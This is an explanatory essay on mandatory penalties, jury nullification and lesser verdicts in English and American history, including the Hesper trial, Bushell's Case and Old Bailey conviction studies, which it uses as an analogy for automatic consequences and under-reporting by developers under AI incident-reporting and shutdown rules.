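# Mandatory Penalties, Jury Nullification and Fixed-Consequence Rules for AI Incident Reporting and Shutdown

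## What are mandatory penalties, jury nullification and fixed-consequence rules?

A *mandatory penalty* is a punishment that must follow conviction. For centuries death was the mandatory penalty for many crimes in England, and the American colonies and states adopted the practice. Jurors who thought death too harsh for the defendant could not change the sentence, so some acquitted people they believed guilty or convicted them of a lesser crime. A similar problem could arise under any rule that fixes the consequence of a finding in advance, including one that would suspend an AI model or penalise its developer after an incident.

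The jurors' questions to the judge survive from a federal trial in San Francisco in August 1893, which makes it an unusually clear example of a jury in this position. On the night of 13 January 1893, Maurice Fitzgerald, second mate of the American ship *Hesper*, disappeared at sea, leaving a good deal of blood on the deck. The captain put the sailors Thomas St. Clair, Herman Sparf and Hans Hansen in irons. One jury convicted St. Clair, and Sparf and Hansen then stood trial together. No witness had seen the killing. The prosecution relied on other seamen's reports of what the three men had said and done, and on confessions by Hansen.

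Federal law at the time had only two kinds of criminal killing, murder and manslaughter, and the penalty for murder on the high seas was death. The judge told the jurors that if a criminal killing had happened at all, nothing in the case could reduce it to manslaughter. They came back with questions, which the US Supreme Court reproduced in a footnote to *Sparf and Hansen v. United States*, its 1895 decision on the sailors' appeal. One juror, who had said he spoke for two, asked whether a guilty verdict meant capital punishment, and the judge said yes. The juror asked whether guilty and not guilty were then the only verdicts open to them. The judge answered that a jury could return manslaughter in a proper case, and that "even in this case you have the physical power to do so", but that jurors should take the law from the court. The juror said this cleared up a misunderstanding, and the jury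 convicted both men of murder.

Sparf won his appeal because the trial judge had let the jury hear, as evidence against him, a confession Hansen made when Sparf was not there. Hansen lost his appeal. *Hans Hansen and Thomas St. Clair* (Lofquist, 2021) reports that he was hanged beside St. Clair at San Quentin on 18 October 1895. *A Double Execution*, a January 1896 newspaper report on Papers Past, includes the statement Hansen left, which said that the three men had agreed to give the mate a severe whipping and that he knew of no plan to kill. He had every reason to say so, and the captain's account of his confession contradicted it. Still, the two jurors had been asking how to treat a man who aided a killing, and they had only two verdicts to choose from.

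Congress changed the penalty fifteen months after the hanging. Jurors who convicted under the same section of the federal code could now add the words "without capital punishment", as Justice Gray explained for the Supreme Court in *Winston v. United States* (1899). This made death a *discretionary penalty*, one that a judge or jury may choose or decline after conviction. A juror who thought a man guilty but undeserving of death could vote to convict him and spare his life.

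### Three verdicts that look alike

Suppose three juries hear the same murder case. The first thinks the defendant probably did it but is not sure, so it acquits, as its instructions require. The second is sure of the defendant's guilt but acquits because it will not send this defendant to the gallows. The third is equally sure but convicts of manslaughter, although nothing in the evidence makes the killing less than murder.

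In *jury nullification*, a jury that rejects a law or its penalty acquits a defendant it believes is guilty. *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined*, a commentary on a proposal to instruct jurors about nullification, defines it strictly as jurors following the judge's directions, finding every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt, and then acquitting on grounds of conscience. The manslaughter verdict does not meet that definition. It is a *lesser verdict*, in which jurors avoid the heavier penalty by convicting the defendant of a milder offence than the evidence supports. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority in *Sparf*, said that a manslaughter verdict against Hansen would have amounted to a "power to commute the punishment for an offence actually committed". The jury would have been setting his punishment while purporting to decide what he did.

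The meaning of "jury nullification" varies, which matters when comparing figures. A 1973 Pennsylvania report, quoted in the US Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), applies the term to any refusal to convict because of the required penalty. A count based on so loose a description may well include lesser verdicts.

Court records don't show whether a jury acquitted out of doubt or mercy, or whether jurors who returned a manslaughter verdict believed the crime was murder. Even a transcript may not settle the matter. The San Francisco jurors asked about the death penalty, but they also asked about aiding and abetting, and about whether a killing at sea could be manslaughter. Gray, dissenting from the decision against Hansen in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S*, read the exchange as real doubt about which crime the men had committed. One can also read it as a search for a way to avoid a death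 sentence. And a juror who dreads a hanging may demand more proof before feeling sure, so there may be no clear answer to whether doubt or mercy produced the acquittal.

A high acquittal rate in capital cases is, by itself, weak evidence of jury nullification, because it could also result from prosecutors bringing poor cases. Better evidence comes from comparing verdicts for the same crime before and after its penalty changed, or from firsthand accounts of what the jurors believed.

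### Why a jury can nullify

Jurors deliberate in private and usually give a verdict without reasons, and an acquittal ends the case. The judge may explain the law to them but, as the majority in *Sparf* accepted, may not order them to convict.

In *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024), the US Supreme Court applied this finality even to a contradictory verdict. Damian McElrath had killed his mother while under the delusion that she was poisoning him. A Georgia jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity on one murder charge and "guilty but mentally ill" on another, although both charges concerned the same stabbing. Georgia's highest court held that the two findings about his state of mind could not both be true, threw out both murder verdicts and allowed a new trial. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the acquittal stood despite the contradiction. Justice Jackson wrote that an acquittal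 may come from compromise, compassion, leniency or a misunderstanding of the law, and that judges may not speculate about which. A jury therefore has an "unreviewable power to return a verdict of not guilty even for impermissible reasons".

Jurors also need to be safe from punishment, and in England that took longer to settle. In the 1660s Chief Justice Kelyng fined juries whose verdicts he disliked. *Bufflehead and Coxcomb*, a history by the London barristers' chambers 6KBW, describes a fine of 100 marks each for a group of Old Bailey jurors who would not convict people tried for attending a Quaker meeting. In 1666 Kelyng heavily fined jurors who insisted on manslaughter after he had told them to find murder. He argued, in a note that Gray quotes, that nobody could retry an acquitted defendant, so without fines "a headstrong jury might overthrow all the course of justice".

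The dispute reached a crisis in 1670, when a London court tried two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, for an unlawful and tumultuous assembly in Gracechurch Street. The jury acquitted them, and the court fined each of the twelve jurors 40 marks for going against the evidence and the court's direction on the law. Edward Bushell was one of four who refused to pay; *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (1986) gives the others as John Hammond, Charles Milson and John Baily. The court sent Bushell to Newgate prison, and he sought a writ of habeas corpus, which obliges a jailer to justify a detention before a court.

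Vaughan, in *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, held the detention unlawful. He reasoned that a judge can say what the law requires only on a given set of facts, and finding the facts is the jury's job, so the judge has no settled facts on which to dictate a verdict. The judge also cannot know what evidence the jurors relied on, because jurors of that period came from the neighbourhood and might know something about the event or the witnesses that nobody had said in court. Two honest people can also hear the same testimony and reach opposite conclusions, much as two judges can read the same case differently. If a judge could dictate the verdict on pain of a fine, Vaughan wrote, the jury would be "but a troublesome delay, great charge, and of no use". He accepted that judges could fine jurors for misconduct, such as slipping away from their fellows or privately taking evidence from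 one side, but not for their verdict.

Much of this defends honest disagreement. Vaughan faulted the case against Bushell partly because nobody had alleged that the jurors acquitted despite knowing the evidence was conclusive, which is roughly what a nullifying juror does. Bushell's Case still protects that juror, because a court that cannot find out what jurors believed cannot tell whether they acquitted out of mercy or because they were unconvinced.

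The court in *Sparf* divided over whether jurors have a *right* to nullify or only the power. Harlan's majority held that jurors have a duty to take the law from the judge. Gray, joined by Justice Shiras, thought they had "the right, as well as the power" to decide every question of law and fact in a criminal case by their own judgment and conscience. The majority view affected mandatory penalties in practice by allowing a trial judge to tell jurors that no lesser verdict was properly open where the evidence supported none. Jurors were then left with the heaviest verdict or acquittal, the choice most likely to tempt a merciful juror to acquit.

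English judges have also resisted the idea that jurors have a right to defy the law. Lord Justice Auld, in a review of the criminal courts that ObiterJ (2024) quotes, called their ability to do so "a blatant affront to the legal process". *R v Webster* (2026) concerned five climate protesters who admitted breaking windows at a bank. Posters near the court told jurors that they had an absolute right to acquit on conscience. The trial judge told the jury that this was wrong, and that it was a crime for a juror to do anything from which others could conclude that the decision would rest on something other than the evidence. He was referring to section 20C of the Juries Act 1974. The jury convicted, and the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. Section 20C limits the immunity that Bushell won, but probably not by much for a juror who keeps quiet, because the offence depends on conduct that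 shows the juror's intention, and a silent vote is little evidence of that.

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected death sentences imposed at a jury's unguided discretion, and some states responded by making death mandatory. On 2 July 1976, the Court upheld guided discretion in *Gregg v. Georgia* and, in *Woodson*, struck down North Carolina's mandatory death sentence for first-degree murder. Evidence of how American jurors behave when death follows automatically from an ordinary murder conviction is therefore effectively all "pre-Gregg", meaning from before that day.

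### From verdicts to AI rules

The structure of the *Hesper* trial can also exist outside a courtroom. A *fixed-consequence rule* names an event or measurement, called the *trigger*, and sets a consequence that follows automatically once the trigger is found to have occurred. The *fact-finder* is whoever decides whether it has occurred. For Hansen, the trigger was murder on the high seas, the fact-finder was the jury and the set consequence was death.

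Under a hypothetical fixed-consequence rule, a developer must withdraw its AI model within 24 hours and keep it offline for 90 days if the model helps a user break into a hospital's computer network. The regulator cannot shorten the 90 days, however slight the harm or however quickly the developer fixes the fault.

A *reporting duty* is an obligation to tell an authority about an incident, regardless of what happens after the report. For example, a law might require a developer to notify the regulator within three days of learning that its model helped someone break into a hospital network. The regulator may then investigate, demand changes or simply file the notice.

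A legislature can adopt either kind of rule without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a report is often how a regulator learns that a trigger has occurred. A developer subject to both invented rules would start its own 90-day suspension by reporting. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, to report *critical safety incidents*. Whether anything automatic follows a report is a separate question. An authority may also hold an *emergency shutdown power*, which is closer to a discretionary penalty because it lets the authority order a model's suspension or restriction without obliging it to. A *safe harbour* reduces or removes the penalty for those who report promptly and in good faith.

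*Under-reporting* means failing to look for, classify or disclose incidents that a rule requires developers to report. A developer might skip the tests that would reveal the hospital break-in, or know what happened and say nothing. It could also log the break-in as a routine misuse case, much as a jury might return a lesser verdict.

Such a rule may also move a choice without removing it. *Displaced discretion* occurs when choice taken away at one stage of a process reappears at another, such as charging or fact-finding. *Woodson* provides an example. Four men took part in a robbery in which one of them shot and killed a cashier. The prosecutor let two plead guilty to lesser offences, refused the same plea from a third, Luby Waxton, without giving a reason, and took Waxton and James Woodson to trial, where conviction carried an automatic death sentence. The judge and jury had no say over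 the sentence, but the prosecutor had a good deal of influence over it through the choice of which pleas to accept.

The argument from juries to AI rules then goes as follows:

1. When a severe consequence follows automatically from a finding, fact-finders become reluctant to make that finding.
2. AI rules could attach severe, automatic consequences to incidents or crossed thresholds.
3. So the triggers in those rules would go unfound or unreported.

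The first premise is historical and depends on what English juries did when the law prescribed death, what American juries and legislatures did before 1976, and whether verdicts changed because the penalty was severe or because it was fixed. This distinction matters for AI because a consequence can be fixed but mild, like a one-day pause, or severe but discretionary. The second premise depends on which current or proposed AI rules fix the consequence in advance.

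Even if both premises are true, the conclusion could fail, because the argument also needs the AI fact-finder to resemble a juror. A juror ordinarily gains nothing from an acquittal and does not have to explain it. A developer deciding whether its own model caused an incident may lose a great deal by finding that it did, and may face a penalty if a regulator later discovers that it hid the fact. The potential loss would make the developer more likely than a juror to avoid that finding, but the risk of a penalty would make it less likely, so much depends on who takes the juror's place. The conclusion can also be checked more directly by asking whether a fixed consequence would discourage reporting, whether the AI incidents of 2026 support the conclusion, and whether developers or operators would evade automatic shutdown rules.

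## What did English juries do when the law prescribed death?

By the early nineteenth century England had more than 200 capital offences, a body of law historians call the Bloody Code. Parliament added them piecemeal. The Black Act of 1723 alone created 50 of them for various acts of theft and poaching, according to doc.surf's *Capital punishment in the United Kingdom*. A person could hang for shoplifting or stealing a sheep. Picking pockets was also a capital crime until 1808, when Sir Samuel Romilly secured a change in the law. EBSCO's *British Parliament Abolishes the Death Penalty* treats that change as the start of reform.

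Death was the mandatory penalty for most of this period, but far fewer people were hanged than the statutes suggest, because jurors, victims and the Crown each had ways to prevent an execution.

### Ways around a death sentence

Many theft laws depended on the value of the stolen goods, which the jury decided. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, William Blackstone explained that stealing goods worth more than twelvepence was grand larceny, for which the common law punishment was death, and stealing anything worth less was petty larceny. The twelvepence line was some 800 years old by then, and money had lost most of its value since it was set. Jurors often valued goods at less than twelvepence when they were worth far more. Blackstone thought this proper as long as it only made up for the fall in the value of money. Beyond that he called it "a kind of pious perjury", since the jurors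 were breaking their oath out of mercy.

Judges knew about the practice, and some accepted it openly. In *State v. Bennet* (1815), the Supreme Court of South Carolina considered whether a jury could return a verdict of petty larceny when the evidence proved a higher value. Justice Nott conceded that this might appear absurd when every witness had sworn to the higher figure, but he wrote that jurors had done it for so long that it had become the law.

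By Blackstone's time, the twelvepence threshold seldom determined whether a thief would hang. Benefit of clergy, an exemption that had once protected only churchmen, now spared most people convicted of simple larceny for the first time. But Parliament had withdrawn the exemption from particular kinds of theft, often setting a new threshold when it did. If the threshold for shoplifting was five shillings, a jury could save a shoplifter from hanging by valuing a stolen roll of cloth at four shillings and tenpence.

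Robbery and rape had no such threshold, so a jury that wanted to avoid a death sentence usually had to acquit. In one story from the period, an Old Bailey judge pointed out a juryman in a blue coat to a colleague and correctly predicted that there would be no capital convictions that day. Juries could also have other motives for acquitting in capital cases. The University of Leicester's *Getting away with murder* (2016), a history blog, describes Old Bailey juries in the 1790s refusing to convict people the government had charged with treason for advocating a wider vote. Those jurors may well have objected to the charge as much as to the punishment.

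Many capital cases never reached a jury. The victim of a crime usually had to bring the prosecution (McCannon and Porreca, 2022, *The Right to Counsel*), so a victim who did not want a thief hanged could do nothing. Patrick Colquhoun, a London police magistrate for 27 years, told a parliamentary committee in 1819 that people were very reluctant to prosecute for forgery, shoplifting, horse stealing and other crimes. John Smith, a banker and member of Parliament, told the same committee that he knew of forgery prosecutions that victims had dropped because of the punishment.

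After a conviction, the Crown could still pardon the offender or substitute a milder punishment. Jurors could encourage a pardon by adding a recommendation of mercy to a guilty verdict. Courts also postponed the execution of pregnant women, many of whom eventually received a pardon, according to Digital Panopticon. From 1823, for any felony except murder, judges could record a death sentence without pronouncing it, which amounted to a reprieve.

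*England's "Bloody Code" in Crisis and Transition* (Devereaux, 2013) reports that in 1760, 67 percent of the people sentenced to death for crimes other than murder at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, were hanged. In 1784, only 36 percent were. The number of hangings still rose from six to 60, because the number of these death sentences rose from about nine to nearly 170.

Courts had to impose the death sentence, but it was often not carried out. A conviction for horse theft therefore carried a serious risk of hanging, but not a certainty. Some jurors probably convicted because they expected a pardon, so English verdicts may understate how reluctant jurors would be to convict if pardons were not available.

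### The bankers' petition of 1830

The clearest complaint that the death penalty was protecting criminals concerned forgery. Thomas Maynard, hanged on 31 December 1829, was the last person executed for forgery in Britain, according to Executed Today. A few months later the home secretary, Robert Peel, introduced a bill that consolidated the forgery laws and kept the death penalty for some forgeries. The Spectator's *Forgery*, an article of 1 May 1830, complained that the bill removed the death penalty only for forgeries that had not recently led to an execution, and so wrote into law what judges, juries and prosecutors were already doing.

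Bankers, the usual victims of forgery, wanted Parliament to go further. On 4 May the reformer Fowell Buxton read the House of Commons a letter from the Sunderland Bank, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates (4 May 1830). The bank had seen "numberless forgeries" in more than fifty years of business and thought the law's inefficacy "most glaring". Ten days later John Smith presented a petition whose three signatories were Rothschild, the bill-broker Sanderson and the firm of Overend, Gurney, which had handled bills worth £30 million in the previous year, according to Hansard (14 May 1830). A speaker in Hansard's *Forgeries Punishment Bill* says that 17 of Edinburgh's 18 bankers signed their own petition.

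The largest petition came from bankers in more than 200 towns, and Henry Brougham presented it on 24 May 1830. In the text printed in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the bankers wrote that they had found "by experience" that executing forgers, or "even the possibility of the infliction of death", prevented the prosecution, conviction and punishment of the criminal. They asked for the protection of "a more lenient law". A speaker estimated that more than 1,000 of the country's 2,000 to 2,400 bankers had signed, but his count included partners who had not signed but whose colleagues had (Hansard, 24 May 1830).

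The bankers' petition is good evidence in one respect, because the bankers had every reason to want forgers convicted and were asking for a milder penalty to get more convictions. But it was part of an organised campaign, and it did not separate victims' reluctance to prosecute from jurors' reluctance to convict. If victims would not prosecute, juries might have been willing to convict but never had the chance. John Smith's testimony in 1819 was about dropped prosecutions, and the petition gives no count of trials or acquittals. A petition that Brougham presented in November 1830 is more direct evidence of jurors' views. It came from Londoners liable to serve on grand juries, which decided whether a charge should go to trial but did not give verdicts. Seven of the signatories had been foremen in the past year. Hansard (19 November 1830) reports that the petitioners objected to the death penalty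 for crimes without violence.

Parliament abolished the death penalty for certain forgeries in 1832.

### What changed when Parliament removed the death penalty

In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, University of Gothenburg economists Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) tested the bankers' claim against Old Bailey verdicts from 1772 to 1871. The court's proceedings survive because a reporter published them after each session, at first largely as entertainment, and historians have since put them online.

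Their main test relies on Parliament having abolished capital punishment in stages. By the economists' dating, it ended for fraud in 1813, shoplifting in 1820, animal theft, coining and forgery in 1832, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, rape in 1841 and arson in 1856. Murder stayed capital throughout, and some other crimes, such as manslaughter, were never capital. The economists could therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in conviction rates for a crime that had just stopped being capital and subtracted the change over the same years for crimes whose status stayed the same. If conviction rates for the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference is the effect of the reform.

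This part of Bindler and Hjalmarsson's study covers about 104,670 jury verdicts from 1803 to 1871, in 25 groups of offences. The results below come from their online appendix and adjust for differences between cases. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the reform had no effect. The second set of p-values is safer to rely on here because it uses a method designed for data with few groups.

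| Outcome | Change after abolition, in percentage points | Usual p-value | p-value for few groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | +7.6 | 0.047 | 0.113 |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Guilty of a lesser offence, among those convicted | −15.3 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Recommended for mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

Convictions on the original charge rose by about 16 percentage points, while convictions of any kind rose by about 8. The difference must come from a fall in lesser verdicts, so of every 16 extra defendants whom juries convicted as charged, roughly eight would previously have gone free and eight would have received a lesser verdict. The evidence for the fall in lesser verdicts is stronger than the evidence for the fall in acquittals, because the rise in overall convictions could be due to chance on the stricter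 test.

The fall in recommendations of mercy suggests that jurors had made them because they disliked the death penalty, rather than because they doubted the defendant's guilt. Jurors who accepted the defendant's guilt but disliked the penalty had a reason to convict and ask for mercy, and they lost much of that reason when the death penalty was removed. Doubt about guilt would have given them no particular reason to do so.

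On the podcast Probable Causation (*Episode 31*, 2020), Hjalmarsson put the rise in overall convictions at about 11 percent of the average conviction rate, which implies that juries convicted roughly seven defendants in ten. Most defendants in this court therefore did not benefit from a merciful jury. Bindler told the American Economic Association, in *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), that the effect was not just a temporary adjustment by jurors.

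#### Differences between crimes and defendants

Juries' behaviour depended on the crime. For violent and sex offences, abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction on any charge by 37 percent, Hjalmarsson said in the Probable Causation interview. For property crimes the rise was only 2 percent and not statistically significant, but convictions on the original charge rose by 21 percent and lesser verdicts fell. She explains that jurors in property cases could usually convict of a lesser offence by adjusting the value of the goods, whereas most violent crimes offered no such option, so jurors who wanted to show mercy had to acquit. The American Economic Association summary gives an overall rise in convictions of 22 percentage points, which does not match the study's tables. That figure probably applies only to violent and sex offences.

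Juries also shielded women more than men. For violent crimes, abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men. *The Persistence of the Criminal Justice Gender Gap* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2020), a later study of nearly 200 years of London trials, found that both juries and judges persistently favoured women. It suggests that an all-male judiciary was protecting women from the harshest punishment available. *The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons*, an earlier version of the main study, reports that the effect of abolition also varied with the defendant's criminal history.

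### Could something else explain the change?

London's criminal justice system changed a great deal in these years. The Metropolitan Police began work in 1829, and prison gradually replaced other punishments. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of changes that influenced all crimes equally, but not of changes that mattered more for the crimes that were losing the death penalty. Better policing, for example, might have strengthened the evidence against burglars without doing much for libel prosecutions.

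A more specific worry is that defence lawyers explain some of the change in verdicts. Until the Prisoners' Counsel Act of 1836, a lawyer could not address the jury for someone accused of a felony, although prosecutors could use lawyers freely. Using the same Old Bailey data, McCannon and Porreca found that felony convictions rose after the Act relative to convictions for misdemeanours, the less serious crimes for which defence lawyers were already common. They think jurors became more willing to convict once trials seemed fairer. The rise did not depend on how harsh the punishment was. Bindler and Hjalmarsson date the end of the death penalty for burglary, robbery, wounding and receiving stolen goods to 1837, a year after the Act, so some of the change in verdicts for those crimes could be due to lawyers. The large group of reforms in 1832 came too early for lawyers to explain any immediate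 effect. It is also hard to see why a fairer trial would make jurors less inclined to undervalue stolen goods.

Parliament might also have abolished the death penalty for a crime just as juries were changing their minds about that crime, which would make the reform appear to cause a shift already under way. Hjalmarsson said there was no sign that people knew which offence would come next, except in the case of forgery, where the bankers had been campaigning for years. She and Bindler found no significant change in conviction rates in the years before the reforms, and their results were much the same when they dropped any one offence, including forgery, from the data.

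#### A different mix of cases

The most serious rival explanation, which the bankers' own complaint suggests, is that bankers changed their behavior and jurors did not. Before 1832, a banker with clear proof against a forger might have kept quiet because he did not want the man hanged. If he was willing to prosecute after 1832, the court would have seen more strong cases and convicted more often.

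Bindler and Hjalmarsson tested for this in two ways. One was to check whether the number of cases rose when the death penalty ended. They found no clear jump, but the test is not very precise. The average offence had only about 68 cases a year, and the estimates in their appendix range from 33 fewer cases a year per offence to 37 more, depending on how the analysis allows for long-term trends. None differs significantly from zero once the standard errors allow for similarities within each offence. The most precise estimate is an increase of about one case, with a margin of error of roughly 14 either way. That makes a huge increase in prosecutions unlikely, but the test would not have detected a modest one. The mix of weak and strong cases could also have changed while the total stayed steady.

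They therefore also searched the trial reports for words such as "evidence", "police" and "witness", looking for signs that the evidence had improved. These words did not become more common around the reforms, and if anything became rarer. A word count is a crude measure of how strong a case is, so to see how crude, they read 301 passages from 1810 to 1850 in which someone at a trial spoke of "evidence". The speaker was affirming that there was some in 80 percent of the passages and denying it in 15 percent. The search shows that talk of proof did not suddenly increase at trials, but the proof itself may still have improved.

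Guilty pleas are less of a problem for the study, which counts jury verdicts, because few defendants pleaded guilty in this period. And if the milder penalty persuaded more of the plainly guilty to plead guilty, juries would have been left with weaker cases, which should have lowered the conviction rate.

#### Getting the dates right

The statutes are complicated and do not always make clear when a crime stopped being capital, so the economists dated each reform to the first year without any death sentences. They could not name an Act for fraud, receiving or perverting the course of justice. For sodomy they used 1832, although the statute they list dates from 1861. They acknowledged that their method probably counts some trials held after a reform as pre-reform trials.

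Errors of this kind can distort a difference-in-differences estimate. Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, cite the study when showing how misdated reforms bias the standard methods. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, reanalysed its data using only five of the sixteen reformed offences, all dated to 1832: animal theft, coining, forgery, sodomy and theft from a place. Convictions on the original charge rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the same unreformed offences as before, almost exactly the original result. Lesser verdicts among the convicted fell by 15.4 points, but with so few reformed offences that estimate is only weakly significant. Convictions on any charge rose by 6.6 points, which could easily be chance.

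They then calculated how much the misdated cases could affect the result. If up to an eighth of the cases had the wrong status, and the errors were unrelated to how juries would have decided, the true rise in convictions on the original charge would be between 16.6 and 18.9 points. Such errors would make the effect look slightly too small, so they cannot explain it. The weak result for overall convictions is also less damaging than it looks, because four of the five offences involve property or money, the crimes in which jurors could show mercy without acquitting.

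The evidence that juries stopped reducing charges is thus fairly strong. They probably also stopped acquitting people, particularly for violent crimes, but the evidence for this is thinner, and a change in the mix of cases could explain part of the fall in acquittals.

### When the convict ships stopped

Bindler and Hjalmarsson's other test concerns *transportation*, which meant shipping convicts to a colony, usually for seven years. Before the American Revolution, about 70 percent of Old Bailey sentences were to transportation and 20 to 25 percent were to death. The American colonies stopped taking convicts in 1776, so judges had to send people to prison or to hulks, old ships moored on the Thames whose inmates worked at clearing the river. Britain resumed transportation in 1787, when it founded a penal colony in Australia.

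Parliament had not planned this change as a sentencing reform, so it could not have been a response to jury behavior. For non-capital crimes, the likely punishment became milder almost overnight, and the chance of conviction rose by about 5 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association summary. The study found no effect for capital crimes. This might be expected, because judges replaced transportation with prison for some of those offenders and with death for others, so the average penalty may not have become milder.

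The evidence on transportation is weaker than the evidence on abolishing the death penalty. So many crimes carried transportation that there was no adequate group of unaffected crimes for comparison, only verdicts from before and after transportation stopped. The war may also have changed much else, including who was tried in London, because some young men who might have stolen may have been in the army. When transportation resumed, conviction rates moved back in the expected direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

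Still, these defendants did not face the death penalty, and juries seem to have become more willing to convict them when the punishment became milder. This bears on whether jurors were reacting to the severity of a punishment or to its being fixed in advance. *The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons* also examines a third change, the abolition of transportation in 1853. It concludes that milder punishments generally made juries harsher, and that ending the death penalty had the largest effect.

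## What did American juries and legislatures do before 1976?

Parliament changed England's capital laws mainly by abolishing the death penalty for one crime after another. American legislatures also shortened their lists of capital crimes, but most of them kept the death penalty for the worst murders and stopped making it automatic. The American record is therefore more direct evidence of what happens when a severe penalty remains available but is no longer mandatory. However, few people counted American verdicts, and nobody counted them as carefully as verdicts can be counted from the Old Bailey's records.

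### From automatic death to jury discretion

In 1791, when the states ratified the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, every state had crimes for which death was the only sentence. *The Supreme Court, Capital Punishment and the Substantive Criminal Law* (Poulos, 1986) reports that most colonies had about ten or twelve capital crimes, which was few by English standards, and that North Carolina had the most, with 21. But murder was defined broadly, as any killing that was not involuntary, provoked, justified or excused. Insulting words did not count as provocation, so a man who killed someone over an insult faced the same sentence as a poisoner.

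Pennsylvania narrowed the mandatory death penalty in 1794 by dividing murder into two degrees. Death remained mandatory for first-degree murder, which included all "wilful, deliberate and premeditated" killings, while second-degree murder carried a prison term. Most states copied the division within a generation. It gave jurors a lawful way to spare defendants who had killed without planning to. Because premeditation is vague and cannot be observed directly, it also made it easy for jurors to return the lesser verdict for killers who had planned the crime.

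The Supreme Court wrote in *McGautha v. California* (1971) that some juries "simply refused to convict of the capital offense" when death seemed clearly wrong for the case, even if the killing was undoubtedly premeditated. The *Fowler v. North Carolina Brief for Petitioner* (Greenberg, Nabrit and colleagues, 1975) quotes this passage on behalf of a man whom North Carolina had sentenced to death. *McGautha* presents the discretionary death penalty as the product of an American "rebellion" against automatic death sentences for murder.

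Tennessee was the first state to make the death penalty discretionary for murder, in 1838. If jurors convicted someone of first-degree murder but stated in their verdict that they had found mitigating circumstances, the judge had to impose life imprisonment. Alabama followed in 1841 and Louisiana in 1846. By 1900, 23 states and the federal government had discretionary death penalties for first-degree murder and other capital crimes, and 14 more states adopted them over the next two decades. Vermont was the only state to reverse the change. It introduced discretion in 1911, returned to mandatory death sentences, apparently because of twenty murders in 1912, and restored discretion in 1957.

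By 1963 the last jurisdictions had given up automatic death sentences for ordinary murder. A few mandatory laws survived for rare crimes such as treason against a state or an assault by a prisoner already serving life. In 1970, only five of the more than 550 people on death row had been sentenced under one of these laws.

In *Roberts v. Louisiana* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court counted at least 27 jurisdictions that divided murder into degrees and later gave juries discretion in sentencing. Narrowing the crime this way evidently had not solved whatever problem their legislatures saw.

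#### Did jury nullification cause the change?

In *Winston*, the 1899 case on the new federal law, the Supreme Court attributed the move away from mandatory death sentences partly to "the reluctance of jurors to concur in a capital conviction" and partly to the hardship of punishing every common-law murder with death. The questions from the *Hesper* jurors fit the Court's point about reluctance. But a House committee said the federal change was in harmony with "a growing public sentiment", and in 1948 the Court wrote that Congress had acted out of dissatisfaction with harsh and antiquated criminal laws. A legislature that found mandatory death sentences too severe might have passed the same law regardless of how its juries behaved.

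Poulos found no evidence that jury nullification was among the Tennessee legislature's concerns, and he calls the usual story part of "the American legal folklore". He also thinks sentencing discretion would have been an odd remedy for nullification, because Tennessee jurors could already spare a murderer's life by convicting him of second-degree murder. Jurors who acquitted him instead must have had a reason other than the death penalty.

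This is a good argument about outright acquittals in states that had degrees of murder. It does not cover a jury like the one in the *Hesper* trial, which could not properly return a lesser verdict. It also does not rule out that lesser verdicts troubled lawmakers. Poulos thinks lawmakers should have cared little about those verdicts, since the jury was speaking for the community. But second-degree murder could carry a sentence as short as two years in North Carolina before 1974, and a legislator might well have objected to that for a planned killing.

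### North Carolina tries both remedies

North Carolina is a useful case because it tried degrees of murder and then discretion, and its officials left reasons for both.

Until 1893, every malicious killing in the state was murder and carried a death sentence. The law also presumed malice when the killer used a deadly weapon. In *State v. Fuller* (1894), which Greenberg and colleagues quote, the state's supreme court wrote that the public had approved of, and often applauded, juries that ignored judges' instructions about that presumption. The court added that once juries got used to disregarding the law in sympathetic cases, other juries did so in worse cases. The legislature had since divided murder into degrees, and the court predicted that "fewer criminals will escape" under a law that matched the public's sense of justice.

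More than fifty years later, in January 1949, a commission that the legislature had set up to improve the courts made much the same complaint. It said juries "quite frequently" refused to convict people of rape or first-degree murder because they did not think the defendant, "although guilty, should suffer death". It proposed that a jury's recommendation of mercy should automatically mean a life sentence, as it already did in the state for burglary and arson. The commission said there was "much testimony" that the rule had helped in those cases. The legislature extended it to rape and murder that year.

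The commission's report explicitly gives jury nullification as a reason for the reform, which answers some of Poulos's doubts, at least for North Carolina. But the passage that later courts relied on contains no count of verdicts, and neither does *Fuller*. Both record what experienced lawyers and officials believed was happening.

Jury discretion in capital sentencing lasted until *Furman* in 1972. North Carolina's murder statute prescribed death but let the jury choose life imprisonment instead. In *State v. Waddell* (1973), the state's supreme court struck out the jury's option and kept the rest, which made death mandatory again. The legislature wrote this rule into a new murder statute in April 1974, although five years earlier it had rejected two proposals to bring back mandatory death sentences for all capital crimes. The state's lawyers explained that legislators now wanted to remove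 all sentencing discretion so that nobody could use *Furman* to challenge the law.

#### Where the discretion went

Prosecutors could still accept guilty pleas to lesser crimes. Greenberg and colleagues list 17 defendants in Wake County alone whom grand juries indicted for capital crimes in the fifteen months after *Waddell* and who then pleaded guilty to lesser offenses. Six were charged with first-degree murder, seven with rape and four with first-degree burglary. Five of the men charged with rape received a year or less for assault, and three of those charged with burglary received suspended sentences.

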